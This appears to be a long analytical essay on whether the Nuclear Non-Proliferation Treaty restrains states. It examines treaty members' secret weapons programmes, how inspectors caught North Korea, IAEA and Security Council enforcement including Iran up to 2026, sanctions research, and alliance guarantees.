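In *Compliance*, Kaplow (2022) also sees the logic of his theory in Japan's repeated reviews of whether to build a bomb. Several secret commissions studied the question between China's 1964 test and the early 1970s. Japanese officials warned the United States that further tests by India or others, or a Chinese build-up, could lead Japan to seek its own deterrent. In a 1974 memo, defence officials argued that if Japan acquired the ability to build a bomb, Washington would offer it a stronger nuclear guarantee for fear of further proliferation.

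These early reviews offer only modest support for the theory. China and India were both outside the treaty, so the warnings are better evidence of Japan's fear of particular countries than of its confidence in other members. The 1974 memo is mostly about bargaining with the United States.

A Japanese defence policy study of 1994–95 concluded that nuclear weapons would not serve Japan's strategic goals, even though North Korea, a fellow treaty member, had just been caught cheating. Japan had then been a member for nearly two decades. Among the disadvantages of acquiring the weapons, the study listed the harm that a breakdown of the nonproliferation regime could do, so Japanese officials evidently thought the regime had some value for Japan. But this was one of several disadvantages, and Japan also had an American guarantee, so the study does not show that Japan would have built a bomb without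 the treaty.

Montgomery and Yoshihara (2026) doubt that Japan's restraint can be taken for granted today. Three nuclear-armed neighbours are enhancing their arsenals, and if South Korea also acquired nuclear weapons, Japan could be the only major power in the area without them. Because South Korea belongs to the treaty, a South Korean bomb would badly damage the regime's record as well as change the regional balance of power. If Japan then built its own, that would be equally consistent with Kaplow's theory and with an ordinary regional arms race.

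## Weapons programmes run by treaty members

Several treaty members have sought nuclear weapons. Kaplow counts 16 states with an active weapons programme at some time since 1968, leaving out the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Nine of the 16 belonged to the treaty for at least part of that time. Two of the nine, Taiwan and South Korea, stopped under American pressure. The table lists the other seven.

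| Member | Ratified or joined | Weapons work | How it came to light | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq | 1969 | 1970s to 1991 | Inspections after the 1991 Gulf War | Defeat in war, then dismantling under UN supervision |
| Libya | 1975 | 1970s to 2003 | American and British intelligence | Muammar Gaddafi renounced it in 2003 |
| North Korea | 1985 | Early 1980s to now | Plutonium analysis in 1992 | It did not end: withdrawal in 2003, test in 2006 |
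| Iran (to 2003) | 1970 | Mid-1980s to 2003, perhaps also 1974–78 | An exile group in 2002, then IAEA inspections | The government halted organised weapons work in 2003 |
| Syria | 1969 | 2000s, to 2007 | Israeli intelligence | Israel bombed the reactor in 2007 |
| Romania | 1970 | 1981–89 | Disclosure by the next government | Revolution in 1989 |
| Yugoslavia | 1970 | 1982–87, after an earlier programme | Research published after the country broke up | The government cancelled it in 1987 |

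IAEA inspectors working under an ordinary safeguards agreement produced the decisive evidence in only one of these cases, North Korea's.

### Disputed dates

Scholars disagree about several of these dates. Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for “Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation”*, date the start of a programme to the year a country's leader authorised it. They seldom know that year for secret programmes, so they use the year when nuclear activity rose noticeably. They count buying any reactor bigger than a small research model as nuclear activity.

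This rule can count a civilian programme as a military one. Jo and Gartzke date Iran's weapons programme from 1974, when the Shah's government founded an atomic energy organisation and signed a ten-year contract for American fuel. A government that wanted only electricity would have done the same. They date Iraq's from 1973 because Iraq began negotiating for French reactors that year.

Jo and Gartzke date Iraq's programme as lasting until 2002, although the 1991 war and the inspections that followed had ended it. A regression that uses their dates therefore counts Iraq as a violator for eleven years too many, which makes the treaty look weaker. Their codebook lists no programme for Libya, which makes the treaty look stronger, and mentions only in a footnote that another scholar, Ariel Levite, lists Libya as "still trying". Kaplow, who updated Jo and Gartzke's dates for his own work, has Libya's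 programme starting in the 1970s. The codebook also contradicts itself on Yugoslavia, dating the start of its first programme to 1948 in the heading and to 1953 in the explanation below.

### Iraq

Iraq ratified the treaty in October 1969, a little over a year after the Ba'ath Party took power. Jo and Gartzke find that Iraq's interest in nuclear weapons may go back to 1970, though its scientists were still doing basic research at the time. France sold Iraq a large research reactor, Osirak, which the IAEA was to inspect. Israel did not trust inspections to keep the reactor peaceful and bombed it in June 1981.

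Iraq then set out to enrich uranium in secret. Its scientists did some of this work at Tuwaitha, the nuclear centre near Baghdad where IAEA inspectors regularly checked the declared reactor fuel. The inspectors found all of the fuel there, but they had no routine right to enter the other buildings on the site.

After the war the Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq far wider powers, and within months they uncovered a huge undeclared programme. CSIS reports that Iraq had a complete weapon design and about 36.3 kg of weapons-grade uranium, enough for a bomb by the IAEA's standard. Arms control experts later concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from its first test.

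These figures make Iraq's secret plants sound more successful than they were. That uranium was research reactor fuel from France and the Soviet Union, and it was under IAEA safeguards. Iraq's own plants had made very little highly enriched uranium by 1991. The government began a crash effort to make one bomb from the safeguarded fuel only after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Inspectors would have noticed the missing fuel at their next visit, so the plan required Iraq to accept that its violation would soon be known.

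The safeguards failed badly in one respect, since Iraq ran a large weapons programme partly on a site that inspectors visited. But they seem to have protected the material they covered. Through the 1980s Iraq left the reactor fuel alone and spent heavily trying to make its own material. A government that had nothing to fear from inspectors would probably have used the fuel sooner.

### North Korea

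In the 1970s North Korea rejected the treaty as "unequal and discriminatory". But it joined the IAEA in 1974, allegedly to learn about reactor design, and in 1977 it accepted inspections of two research facilities at Yongbyon. Jo and Gartzke date its weapons programme from 1982, when South Korean intelligence first reported construction there, though they think it could have started as early as 1980.

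Peh and Park explain why North Korea changed its mind about the treaty. The country was short of energy, and South Korea already had a working nuclear power station. The Soviet Union offered four power reactors if North Korea joined, a condition the United States was pressing Moscow to insist on. North Korea joined in December 1985.

North Korea then took more than six years to conclude its safeguards agreement, and demanded inspections of American bases in South Korea in return. Russia threatened to stop supplying oil, weapons and nuclear fuel. A historian quoted by Peh and Park thinks Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, was willing to comply but wanted "as high a price as possible", including direct talks with Washington. During this delay, North Korea separated plutonium with no treaty inspectors present.

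When North Korea finally declared its facilities in 1992, it listed one working reactor and two larger ones under construction. The smaller of those two, at 50 megawatts, could have made 40 to 50 kg of plutonium a year, enough for five to ten warheads. The IAEA carried out six inspections between May 1992 and February 1993.

The inspectors caught North Korea's false account of its past work by dating the plutonium. Reactor plutonium contains plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining plutonium-241 atom, and t is the number of years since separation, then approximately:

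R = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

Plutonium can be dated by its ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241, which is about 5 per cent one year after separation, 10 per cent after two years and 16 per cent after three. North Korea had declared a single separation in 1990, so all its residues should have been the same age, but their ages differed.

After refusing to let inspectors into two waste sites, North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. Peh and Park see this as an attempt to create a crisis that would force the United States to negotiate. Washington did agree to talks, and North Korea suspended its notice.

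Inspectors left North Korea in March 1994 after further disputes, and the country then quit the IAEA. The Clinton administration sought UN sanctions and considered air strikes on the reactors, but judged the likely harm from a war too great. In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised to stay in the treaty and freeze its plutonium plants. In return, the United States promised to provide energy aid, ease economic sanctions and give an assurance that it would not attack.

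The freeze held until 2002. If North Korea had finished the 50-megawatt reactor and run it for five of those eight years, it could have made 200 to 250 kg of plutonium, enough for 25 to 50 warheads. Peh and Park give the treaty part of the credit because inspectors had established the violation that led to the talks. That seems fair, but North Korea froze its plants in exchange for American aid and promises, and it was already breaking the treaty when it made the deal.

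The agreement also limited inspectors to monitoring the frozen plants, so they could not search for undeclared ones. North Korea began a secret uranium enrichment programme that became known in 2002, and the Agreed Framework then collapsed. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Much of its plutonium came from fuel that had been in its reactor before the freeze, when the country was still a treaty member.

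### Whether they joined in order to cheat

North Korea comes closest to having joined in bad faith, because by Jo and Gartzke's dates it already had a weapons programme when it joined. Even so, it seems to have joined mainly to get Soviet reactors, not to disguise the programme. Libya is similar. King Idris's government signed the treaty in 1968, but Gaddafi ratified it in 1975, after he had shown interest in getting a bomb.

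Three governments inherited their membership from earlier leaders. Iran ratified under the Shah, and the revolutionaries who overthrew him in 1979 did not withdraw. Farago traces their interest in a nuclear deterrent to the Iran-Iraq War, when foreign powers armed Iraq and overlooked its use of chemical weapons. Yugoslavia ratified under Tito, who had stopped its first programme in the early 1960s. The second, Program A, began in 1982, two years after Tito's death, when Admiral Branko Mamula became defence secretary. Syria ratified in 1969, the year before Hafez al-Assad took power, and built its secret reactor under his son Bashar.

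In Iraq and Romania, the same regime ratified the treaty and later broke it. Nicolae Ceaușescu had led Romania since March 1965. According to a Wilson Center issue brief, American officials wanted to reward his independence from Moscow, which helped Romania's requests for Western nuclear technology. He may have hoped that joining the treaty would help too. But Jo and Gartzke date his weapons programme from 1981, eleven years after ratification, so he seems more likely to have changed his mind than to have planned to deceive from the start.

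According to these dates, five of the seven had no active weapons programme when they ratified, unless Iraq's early research counts as one. Their ratification fits the screening theory well, but a treaty that only screens cannot stop members from changing their minds later. These five are better tests of constraint than Bolivia or Mexico, because their governments came to want a bomb. The treaty did not stop any of them from starting a programme, but the table would not include any government that held back because it was a member.

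Kaplow suggests that doubts about the treaty encouraged some of the early violators. In the 1970s many important states had not joined, and governments in Iraq, Iran and Libya may have expected others to get the bomb anyway. He also points out that the 1990s were the only decade of the nuclear age in which no new country started a programme. That fits his theory that compliance encourages more compliance, but the end of the Cold War could also explain it.

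### Whether secrecy slowed the work

The political scientist Vipin Narang argues that hiding a nuclear programme makes it less efficient and gives other governments more time to find it. In MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, he calls hiding "a very risky strategy, as most get caught along the way", citing Libya, Iraq and Syria. He thinks North Korea succeeded because China protected it.

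Iraq's programme is an example of this inefficiency. One of its main enrichment methods used giant magnets to separate uranium isotopes. The United States had given up this method after the Second World War because it used so much electricity, but Iraq could obtain many of the parts without alerting exporters.

Jo and Gartzke's dates allow a rough comparison of how quickly states inside and outside the treaty developed nuclear weapons. Outside it, South Africa took 8 years from the start of its programme to its first weapon, Israel took 11 and Pakistan took 15. India took 16 years, counting from 1972, although it tested a device after two. North Korea took 24 years to reach its first test, about 17 of them as a treaty member. Iraq, also a member, had no bomb after 18 years.

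Membership is only one possible reason for the difference. Israel, Pakistan and South Africa also worked in secret, so concealment burdened states outside the treaty too. Iraq had a further reason to hide its work after 1981, when Israel bombed the one large reactor Iraq had built openly. Bad management may also have slowed some of these programmes. The treaty itself added only that members had to hide their work from inspectors already in the country and could not use declared fuel without risking discovery.

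Members also succeeded less often. Only one of the nine built a bomb, compared with four of the seven states in Kaplow's count that were outside the treaty (India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa). The other three, Argentina, Brazil and Sweden, did not. If membership had no effect on whether a programme succeeded, a gap at least this wide would still appear by chance about one time in ten.

Even this weak result depends on which states are compared. Jo and Gartzke judge that Israel had its weapon components ready in 1966, before there was a treaty to join, so its success is not evidence that staying out helped. Dropping Israel lowers the outsiders' success rate to three in six. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, doubt that Argentina was trying to build a bomb. They think it wanted technological independence, and say much the same of Brazil. Dropping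 those two as well would raise the rate to three in four. The gap could also exist because the most determined governments refused to join.

### Whether nuclear aid helped members cheat

In a 2014 study, Brown and Kaplow linked IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle to weapons programmes. They looked at that help separately because much of the agency's technical assistance, such as radiotherapy for cancer, has nothing to do with weapons.

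Governments that already wanted a bomb had reason to ask for such help, and that alone could produce the correlation. The way scholars date programmes could strengthen it. Jo and Gartzke treat construction of an enrichment or plutonium separation plant as a sign that a secret weapons programme has begun. If Brown and Kaplow used similar dates, as Kaplow did in his work on compliance, a state that received help with such a plant would be more likely to count as having a programme, even if it wanted only fuel.

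*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) finds that states with nuclear power stations operating or under construction have not been significantly more likely to pursue weapons. This is consistent with Brown and Kaplow, because a country can run a power station on imported fuel without learning how to enrich uranium or separate plutonium.

The best-known help to the members in the table came from individual governments and smugglers, not from the IAEA. France sold Iraq its reactor, Syria's reactor followed a North Korean design, and the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network sold enrichment technology to Libya and Iran. Brown and Kaplow's result is therefore a good reason for caution about fuel-cycle projects, but weak evidence that aid under the treaty led many members to violate it.

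### No bomb under inspection

CSIS's strongest argument for the treaty is that no state has produced nuclear weapons while subject to it and its safeguards. There is a good case that inspections contributed to this. Iraq avoided using its safeguarded fuel in its weapons programme until it was preparing for war, and CSIS argues that North Korea left the treaty because it did not want inspectors present while it finished its bomb.

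The claim is less certain for North Korea than it sounds. The IAEA estimated that North Korea had separated roughly enough plutonium for a bomb by 1992, but nobody outside the country knows whether it built one before it withdrew from the treaty. North Korea also had no full safeguards agreement for most of its first seven years in the treaty, so a bomb built then would have broken the treaty without counting against the claim.

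The claim also credits inspections for the failure of programmes that other events ended. War stopped Iraq's programme, Israeli aircraft destroyed Syria's reactor, and a revolution removed Ceaușescu in Romania. If Saddam Hussein had not invaded Kuwait, his scientists could have continued their secret work for years, and the inspectors' record up to 1990 gives no reason to think they would have found it.

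The largest omission is that a state can do most of the work on a weapon as a member and leave before the last step. Suppose a country needs ten years to build its plants and produce fissile material, and another six months to turn the material into a weapon. It can complete the ten years under safeguards, with a plausible civilian purpose, and then give the three months' notice that Article X requires. If it waits for the notice to expire before starting on the weapon, it will never have built a bomb under inspection, and other governments will have nine months to respond.

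That warning is still valuable. A state outside the treaty could do the same work without inspectors measuring its stockpile or a withdrawal alerting other governments. Only one member has used this route in more than fifty years, which is also some evidence for the treaty, although most members never wanted a bomb. But a warning helps only if other governments can act on it, and they did not stop North Korea in the three years and nine months between its withdrawal announcement and its first test.

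## The treaty as a legal basis for punishing violators

The NPT contains no penalties, so governments that want to punish a violator have to use other law, usually the IAEA's founding statute and the UN Charter. Governments can stop a case at almost every stage of that process.

### From an inspector's report to a sanction

1. Inspectors report a suspected breach of a state's safeguards agreement to the IAEA's director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors.
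2. The Board, on which 35 governments sit, votes on whether the state is in non-compliance. A simple majority is enough.
3. The Board reports the state to the UN Security Council. The statute requires this but sets no deadline.
4. The Council decides whether the situation threatens international peace. If so, it can order sanctions that every UN member must apply. This takes nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members, which are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states.
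5. Governments put the sanctions into national law, and some add heavier ones of their own.

The Board decides whether a state has complied with its safeguards agreement, not whether it has violated the treaty's ban on nuclear weapons. A finding of non-compliance can mean that a state hid material or obstructed inspectors, but it does not establish that the state was building a bomb.

A finding of non-compliance is also a political decision. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. The IAEA Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea non-compliant, though it found six other states non-compliant between 1991 and 2011.

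| State | Finding | What the Security Council did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq | 1991 | Condemned the breach, having already imposed sanctions over the invasion of Kuwait |
| Romania | 1992 | Nothing |
| North Korea | 1993 | Called on it to comply, but imposed no sanctions until 2006 |
| Libya | 2004 | Welcomed its decision to disarm |
| Iran | 2005 | Ordered it to stop enriching uranium, then imposed sanctions from December 2006 |
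| Syria | 2011 | Nothing |

Romania and Libya had given up their programmes and reported themselves, so there was little reason to punish them. Russia and China opposed action against Syria. Iran is the only one of the six that the Council sanctioned without being prompted by a war or a nuclear test.

### What a breach adds

The Security Council can act without a breach of the NPT. It can respond to any threat to the peace, and its members can call a nuclear programme a threat whether or not the state has signed any treaty.

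The treaty can still make punishment more likely by producing evidence, as it did when inspectors proved North Korea's declaration false. India, by contrast, could test a device in 1974 without breaking any agreement with the IAEA, because the plutonium came from a reactor the agency did not inspect.

A breach may also make it easier for governments to agree on a penalty. In a set of reviews by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), Matthew Fuhrmann suggests that the treaty helps governments justify sanctions because it clarifies what states should and should not do. He thinks broad multilateral sanctions have been more likely since the treaty took effect. Iran is the best case for testing this because it has faced sanctions both with and without a finding against it.

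### Iran's first referral

By November 2003 inspectors had established that Iran had hidden enrichment work for 18 years. The Board had grounds to find Iran in non-compliance but held back while Britain, France and Germany negotiated. Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and to admit inspectors under the Additional Protocol. The talks broke down in 2005, and that September the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to one. Twelve members abstained, including Russia and China.

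The Board reported Iran to the Council in February 2006, this time with Russian and Chinese votes. In July the Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment. The NPT does not forbid enrichment, and Iran objected that the treaty gave it a right to peaceful nuclear technology. When Iran refused, the Council imposed sanctions in December 2006 and tightened them three times by 2010. The safeguards breach had given the Council a reason to create a new obligation stricter than the treaty's, and the sanctions formally punished Iran for defying that obligation.

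The UN sanctions were fairly narrow. They mainly restricted nuclear, missile and arms trade and froze the assets of named people and companies. US and EU measures did more damage. The United States threatened to cut off foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank, and the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in July 2012. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment and closer inspection, and the UN lifted its sanctions in January 2016.

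Iran is the best case for the treaty as a basis for punishment. Russia and China both had commercial ties with Iran and reasons to frustrate American policy, yet they voted for every round of sanctions. But the sanctions are not the only explanation for the nuclear deal, since the United States also conceded that Iran could keep some enrichment.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Britain, France and Germany objected. Iran's oil exports nevertheless fell even lower than in 2013, because foreign companies feared losing access to American banks and customers. Severe economic pressure therefore did not require a legal breach. But the United States was far more diplomatically isolated than in 2012, and China later bought enough Iranian oil for exports to recover. Iran began to exceed the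 deal's limits in 2019.

### The restored sanctions and the attacks

The 2015 deal had an unusual clause, known as *snapback*, for restoring UN sanctions. If one of the remaining parties complained that Iran was seriously breaking the deal, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to end sanctions relief but not to preserve it.

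On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board again found Iran in non-compliance (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August. The UN sanctions returned at the end of September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

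Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the June 2025 attacks. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), it later let inspectors into undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power station, but not into the bombed ones. American and Israeli forces began attacking again on 28 February 2026 and hit more nuclear facilities. In June 2026 the IAEA's Board demanded access but did not refer Iran to the Security Council, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access* (2026).

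The vote to refer Iran on 9 September 2026 passed by 23 to three, with eight abstentions. Russia and China, which had voted to refer Iran in 2006, voted against, and the Arms Control Association thinks their opposition makes Security Council action unlikely. Iran's obligation to admit inspectors was the same as in 2006, but relations among the great powers and the circumstances of the breach had changed. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argued that safe access to bombed sites was "materially impossible".

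Inspections had not recovered by late autumn. At a Security Council meeting in October, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, urged Iran to admit inspectors immediately to verify its nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). President Masoud Pezeshkian had said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. On 19 November Iran said it would not accept unlimited inspections while under military threat, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state television channel.

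In September, members of Iran's parliament submitted a bill to leave the NPT, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). On 23 November, Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs a parliamentary committee, told RIA Novosti that several such bills were ready and that parliament was waiting for the country's leaders to decide. Iran could use the bills as a threat in negotiations without passing any of them, as North Korea used its withdrawal notice in 1993.

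### Enforcement, or a reason to leave

Supporters of the American position see these events as enforcement. Iran hid its enrichment plants, defied the Council's orders and later enriched uranium far beyond what power reactors need. The American ambassador to the IAEA, speaking also for Britain, France and Germany, defended the September referral as a message that "safeguards obligations are not optional". Supporters argue that safeguards will not deter other states if one state can ignore inspectors without consequences.

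That is a better defence of the referral and the sanctions than of the attacks. The Security Council did not authorise the attacks, and Israel has never joined the treaty. The Arms Control Association calls the June 2025 strikes illegal. The strikes also ended the inspections that had shown how much enriched uranium Iran had and where it was. The Board's finding came only a day before the first attack, far too late to have prompted a campaign of that size, though it may have helped Israel justify the campaign.

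Iranian critics of the treaty draw the opposite lesson. Iran admitted inspectors to its main enrichment plants, which foreign aircraft then bombed, while North Korea expelled its inspectors, built a bomb and has not been attacked. Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) reports that Qashqavi, a senior member of parliament, questioned what the treaty was still good for after the attacks. The Security Council raised a similar concern in 1981, when it unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor as a serious threat to the whole safeguards system.

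Iran was not a compliant member, however, so its treatment does not show that compliance is useless. It also stayed in the treaty through both wars, which suggests that its leaders still saw some value in membership or some disadvantage in leaving. Russia and China might find it harder to defend Iran if it left.

What other governments learn depends on whether they think they could have avoided the same fate by complying. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist who studies nuclear sanctions, made this point years before the attacks, in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019). A threat deters only if a government expects to escape punishment by holding back. Let x be the chance of punishment if it seeks a bomb and y the chance if it does not. With S again as the harm the punishment does and V as the value of the programme, the threat deters if:

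(x − y) × S > V

Suppose S is 300 and V is 100. If the government expects punishment with a probability of 60 per cent when it seeks a bomb and 10 per cent when it does not, the left-hand side is 150, which is more than V, and it holds back. If the probability of being punished without seeking a bomb rises to 40 per cent, the left-hand side falls to 60 and the government goes ahead, even though the punishment for cheating is as likely and as harsh as before.

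Miller thinks American policy had for decades been making it more likely that states would be punished even if they complied. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after 1991 but remained under crippling sanctions, and the United States then invaded. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's programme in 2003, and eight years later a NATO air campaign helped to overthrow him. In 2018 the United States withdrew from the Iran deal, punishing a government that was complying. A breach of the treaty can provide a clear trigger for punishment, but the threat of punishment deters other states only if those that comply are left alone.

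### Sanctions that work before they start

Sanctions on nuclear programmes have a poor record. Of the states that faced major nuclear sanctions, only Libya and South Africa voluntarily abandoned weapons programmes, according to Uppsala University (2025). Miller's *Stopping the Bomb* (2018) finds that American sanctions against programmes already under way succeeded in three of 22 cases, or 14 per cent. The two tallies use different definitions of success. Miller's list of failures includes sanctions on South Africa from 1975 to 1982, years before it disarmed.

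*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that this record hides most of what sanctions achieve. Before the mid-1970s the United States seldom threatened them. Congress then passed laws requiring the government to cut off aid to countries that took certain steps towards a bomb, which made the threat believable. Governments that depended on American trade, aid or troops now had much to lose and usually did not start a programme. The governments that started one anyway mostly had little to lose, so the United States ended up imposing sanctions where they were least likely to work.

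Suppose 20 governments are considering building nuclear weapons, and 12 of them depend on the United States. The threat of US sanctions stops all 12. The other eight start programmes, the United States imposes sanctions on them, and one gives up. Counting only the cases where sanctions were imposed gives a success rate of one in eight, but including the governments that never started raises it to 13 in 20.

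Miller tested the argument on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, together with a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. The central comparison is between states that depended heavily on the United States and states that did not, before and after the laws of the 1970s. In simplified form, with p as the probability that a state pursues nuclear weapons:

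ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × dependence + c × after 1976 + d × (dependence × after 1976) + other variables

If Miller is right, dependence on the United States should reduce pursuit more after 1976 than before. The results fit this prediction, as states that depended on the United States were less likely to pursue the bomb once the threat was credible. Miller (2014) concludes in a dissertation on the same subject that this deterrent effect largely explains why proliferation declined. According to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen states began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

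Miller's theory also explains the rare cases in which sanctions stop a programme that has already begun. This can happen if the programme's leaders underestimated the risk or cost of sanctions. South Korea and Taiwan started their programmes before the American sanctions laws existed. Iraq and, for a time, Iran backed down when they faced broad international sanctions and not just American ones. The treaty may therefore have a role in the theory, because a breach can turn American sanctions into international ones.

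### Separating the treaty from the threat

In another model, which included NPT ratification, Miller found that dependence on the United States and ratification each significantly reduced the odds that a state would pursue nuclear weapons. The ratification result has the same selection problem as other estimates of the treaty's effect, but it is evidence against the idea that American pressure explains all of that apparent effect.

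Fuhrmann pointed out that the model does not capture what the treaty's existence changed for every state. The NPT took effect in 1970 and Miller's second period begins after 1976, so a variable for the years since 1970 would differ from Miller's only in the seven years from 1970 to 1976. A regression would therefore have very little data for separating the treaty's effect from that of the American laws. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, noted that the main exporting states also began to coordinate their controls in the mid-1970s.

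Miller replied that the first six years suggest the treaty was not enough. Between 1970 and 1976, Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa started weapons programmes. These cases are weak evidence about the effect of ratification, since Pakistan and South Africa stayed out of the treaty and South Korea began before it ratified. They are somewhat better evidence that the treaty's mere existence did not deter states outside it.

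Miller's stronger reply to Macdonald is that export controls should have restrained states everywhere, but no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a weapons programme since the late 1970s, while several others have. The same reasoning applies to the treaty, because a worldwide rule cannot by itself explain a change concentrated among states aligned with the United States. But the treaty could have made American threats to those states more believable, as Fuhrmann suggests, and then it would be impossible to separate the treaty's effect from that of the threats with these data.

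Another weakness is that the measure of dependence includes American troops, who protect a country as well as giving Washington leverage over it. Miller concedes that the book relies mainly on what governments did, with little evidence from inside those governments that they acted out of fear of sanctions.

### Penalties without a breach

India and Pakistan got the bomb without breaking the treaty, but the United States still punished them under its own laws. After India's first test, Congress adopted the Symington amendment of 1976, which barred aid to countries that traded in enrichment technology without full safeguards, and the Glenn amendment of 1977, which covered plutonium separation and nuclear tests. The Pressler amendment of 1985 required the president to certify each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device before it could receive aid.

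American penalties on Pakistan changed with American strategy. The United States cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment programme. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and by 1981 the United States was sending Pakistan money and weapons again. It stopped in 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan and the American president would no longer certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device.

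India and Pakistan both tested weapons in May 1998, and the Glenn amendment required President Clinton to impose sanctions. Within months Congress let him waive many of them for a year. In 1999 it let him waive all the sanctions under the three amendments indefinitely, according to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000). In the same law, Congress described broad export controls on Indian and Pakistani organisations as "inconsistent" with American security interests. President Bush waived most of the remaining sanctions in September 2001, when the United States needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at American urging, exempted India from its rule against nuclear exports to countries without full safeguards.

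Other governments joined in at first. Japan suspended new aid loans to both countries, and the leading industrial democracies held up some World Bank lending. The Security Council unanimously condemned the tests and urged both states to join the NPT, but France and Russia opposed sanctions and the Council imposed none.

By contrast, the Security Council unanimously imposed sanctions within five days of North Korea's first test, in October 2006, and demanded that the country return to the treaty. After later tests, the Council banned North Korean exports of coal, textiles and seafood and limited the country's oil imports. The sanctions have lasted twenty years, although Russia has weakened them and in 2024 vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored violations.

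Either the treaty or diplomatic relations could explain why other countries treated North Korea more harshly than India. North Korea had cheated as a member and then left, but it was also poor, isolated and hostile to the United States, Japan and South Korea, while India was a large democracy that several great powers wanted as a partner. No friendly, important state has tested a bomb after breaking the treaty, so there is no direct way to separate the two explanations. South Korea's mild treatment in 2004 suggests that friendship helps members too, though its experiments were tiny.

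A breach probably widens the coalition for punishing a violator when the great powers are already willing to cooperate. Russia and China voted for sanctions on Iran from 2006 to 2010, and it is hard to imagine them doing so if Iran, like India, had never promised to accept inspections. Syria in 2011 and Iran in 2026 show that a formal finding of noncompliance cannot create that willingness.

A treaty breach can indirectly lengthen a penalty by bringing the case to the Security Council. Congress could weaken US sanctions on India and Pakistan by changing its own laws, but UN sanctions with no expiry date remain until the Council votes to lift them, and any permanent member can veto that vote. Still, the length of a penalty is a poor guide to its effect, as North Korea has kept its weapons through two decades of UN sanctions.

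## Superpower pressure and alliance guarantees

The United States has promised to defend dozens of countries, including many of those best able to build a bomb. Some scholars therefore argue that these states abstained because a superpower protected or threatened them, and that the treaty was only a record of that restraint. Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, credits the lack of proliferation mainly to a political climate that the United States created. Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2015), in *Forum, No. 8*, note that the Soviet Union wanted the same result, and that both superpowers used tools outside the treaty, from nuclear umbrellas to threats of sanctions.

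Protection and coercion are different causes of nuclear restraint. A nuclear umbrella removes an ally's motive for building a bomb. Under coercion, the ally still has the motive but forgoes the bomb because its protector threatens to leave if it builds one.

### How a guarantee works in both directions

Let D be what an ally would lose if an enemy attacked and nobody helped, and r the chance that its protector would come. As insurance against abandonment, a bomb of its own is worth:

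(1 − r) × D

A threat to end the alliance puts at stake:

r × D

Suppose D is 100. If the ally thinks its protector 90 per cent reliable, the bomb is worth 10 and the threat would cost it 90, so it gives way. At 40 per cent the bomb is worth 60 and the threat costs only 40. A protector that allies no longer trust thus gives them more reason to want a bomb and has less power to stop them. (This is a crude sketch. It ignores the cost of a weapons programme, and a finished bomb would replace some of the lost protection.)

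Even a good guarantee leaves an ally some motive to seek nuclear weapons, because no ally can be sure that the guarantee will last. Miller (2016), reviewing Gene Gerzhoy's work on alliances in *Article Review 50*, reports that 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

### West Germany before it signed

West Germany's leaders were interested in a nuclear bomb even though their country had perhaps the strongest security guarantee the United States has ever given. Hundreds of thousands of American troops defended West Germany, and its own soldiers had physical access to American nuclear weapons on its soil.

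*Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy, 2015) studies West Germany from 1954 to 1969 and argues that American protection alone did not end its interest in nuclear weapons. It argues that the United States also had to threaten to abandon West Germany, while promising to stay if it complied. After Chancellor Adenauer signed a friendship treaty with France in January 1963, the Kennedy administration warned that American troops might leave Europe. The administration also offered West Germany a share in the Multilateral Force, a proposed fleet with mixed NATO crews and American nuclear missiles. When President Johnson dropped that plan, West German leaders again showed interest in nuclear weapons, and gave up the idea only after more American pressure and new assurances.

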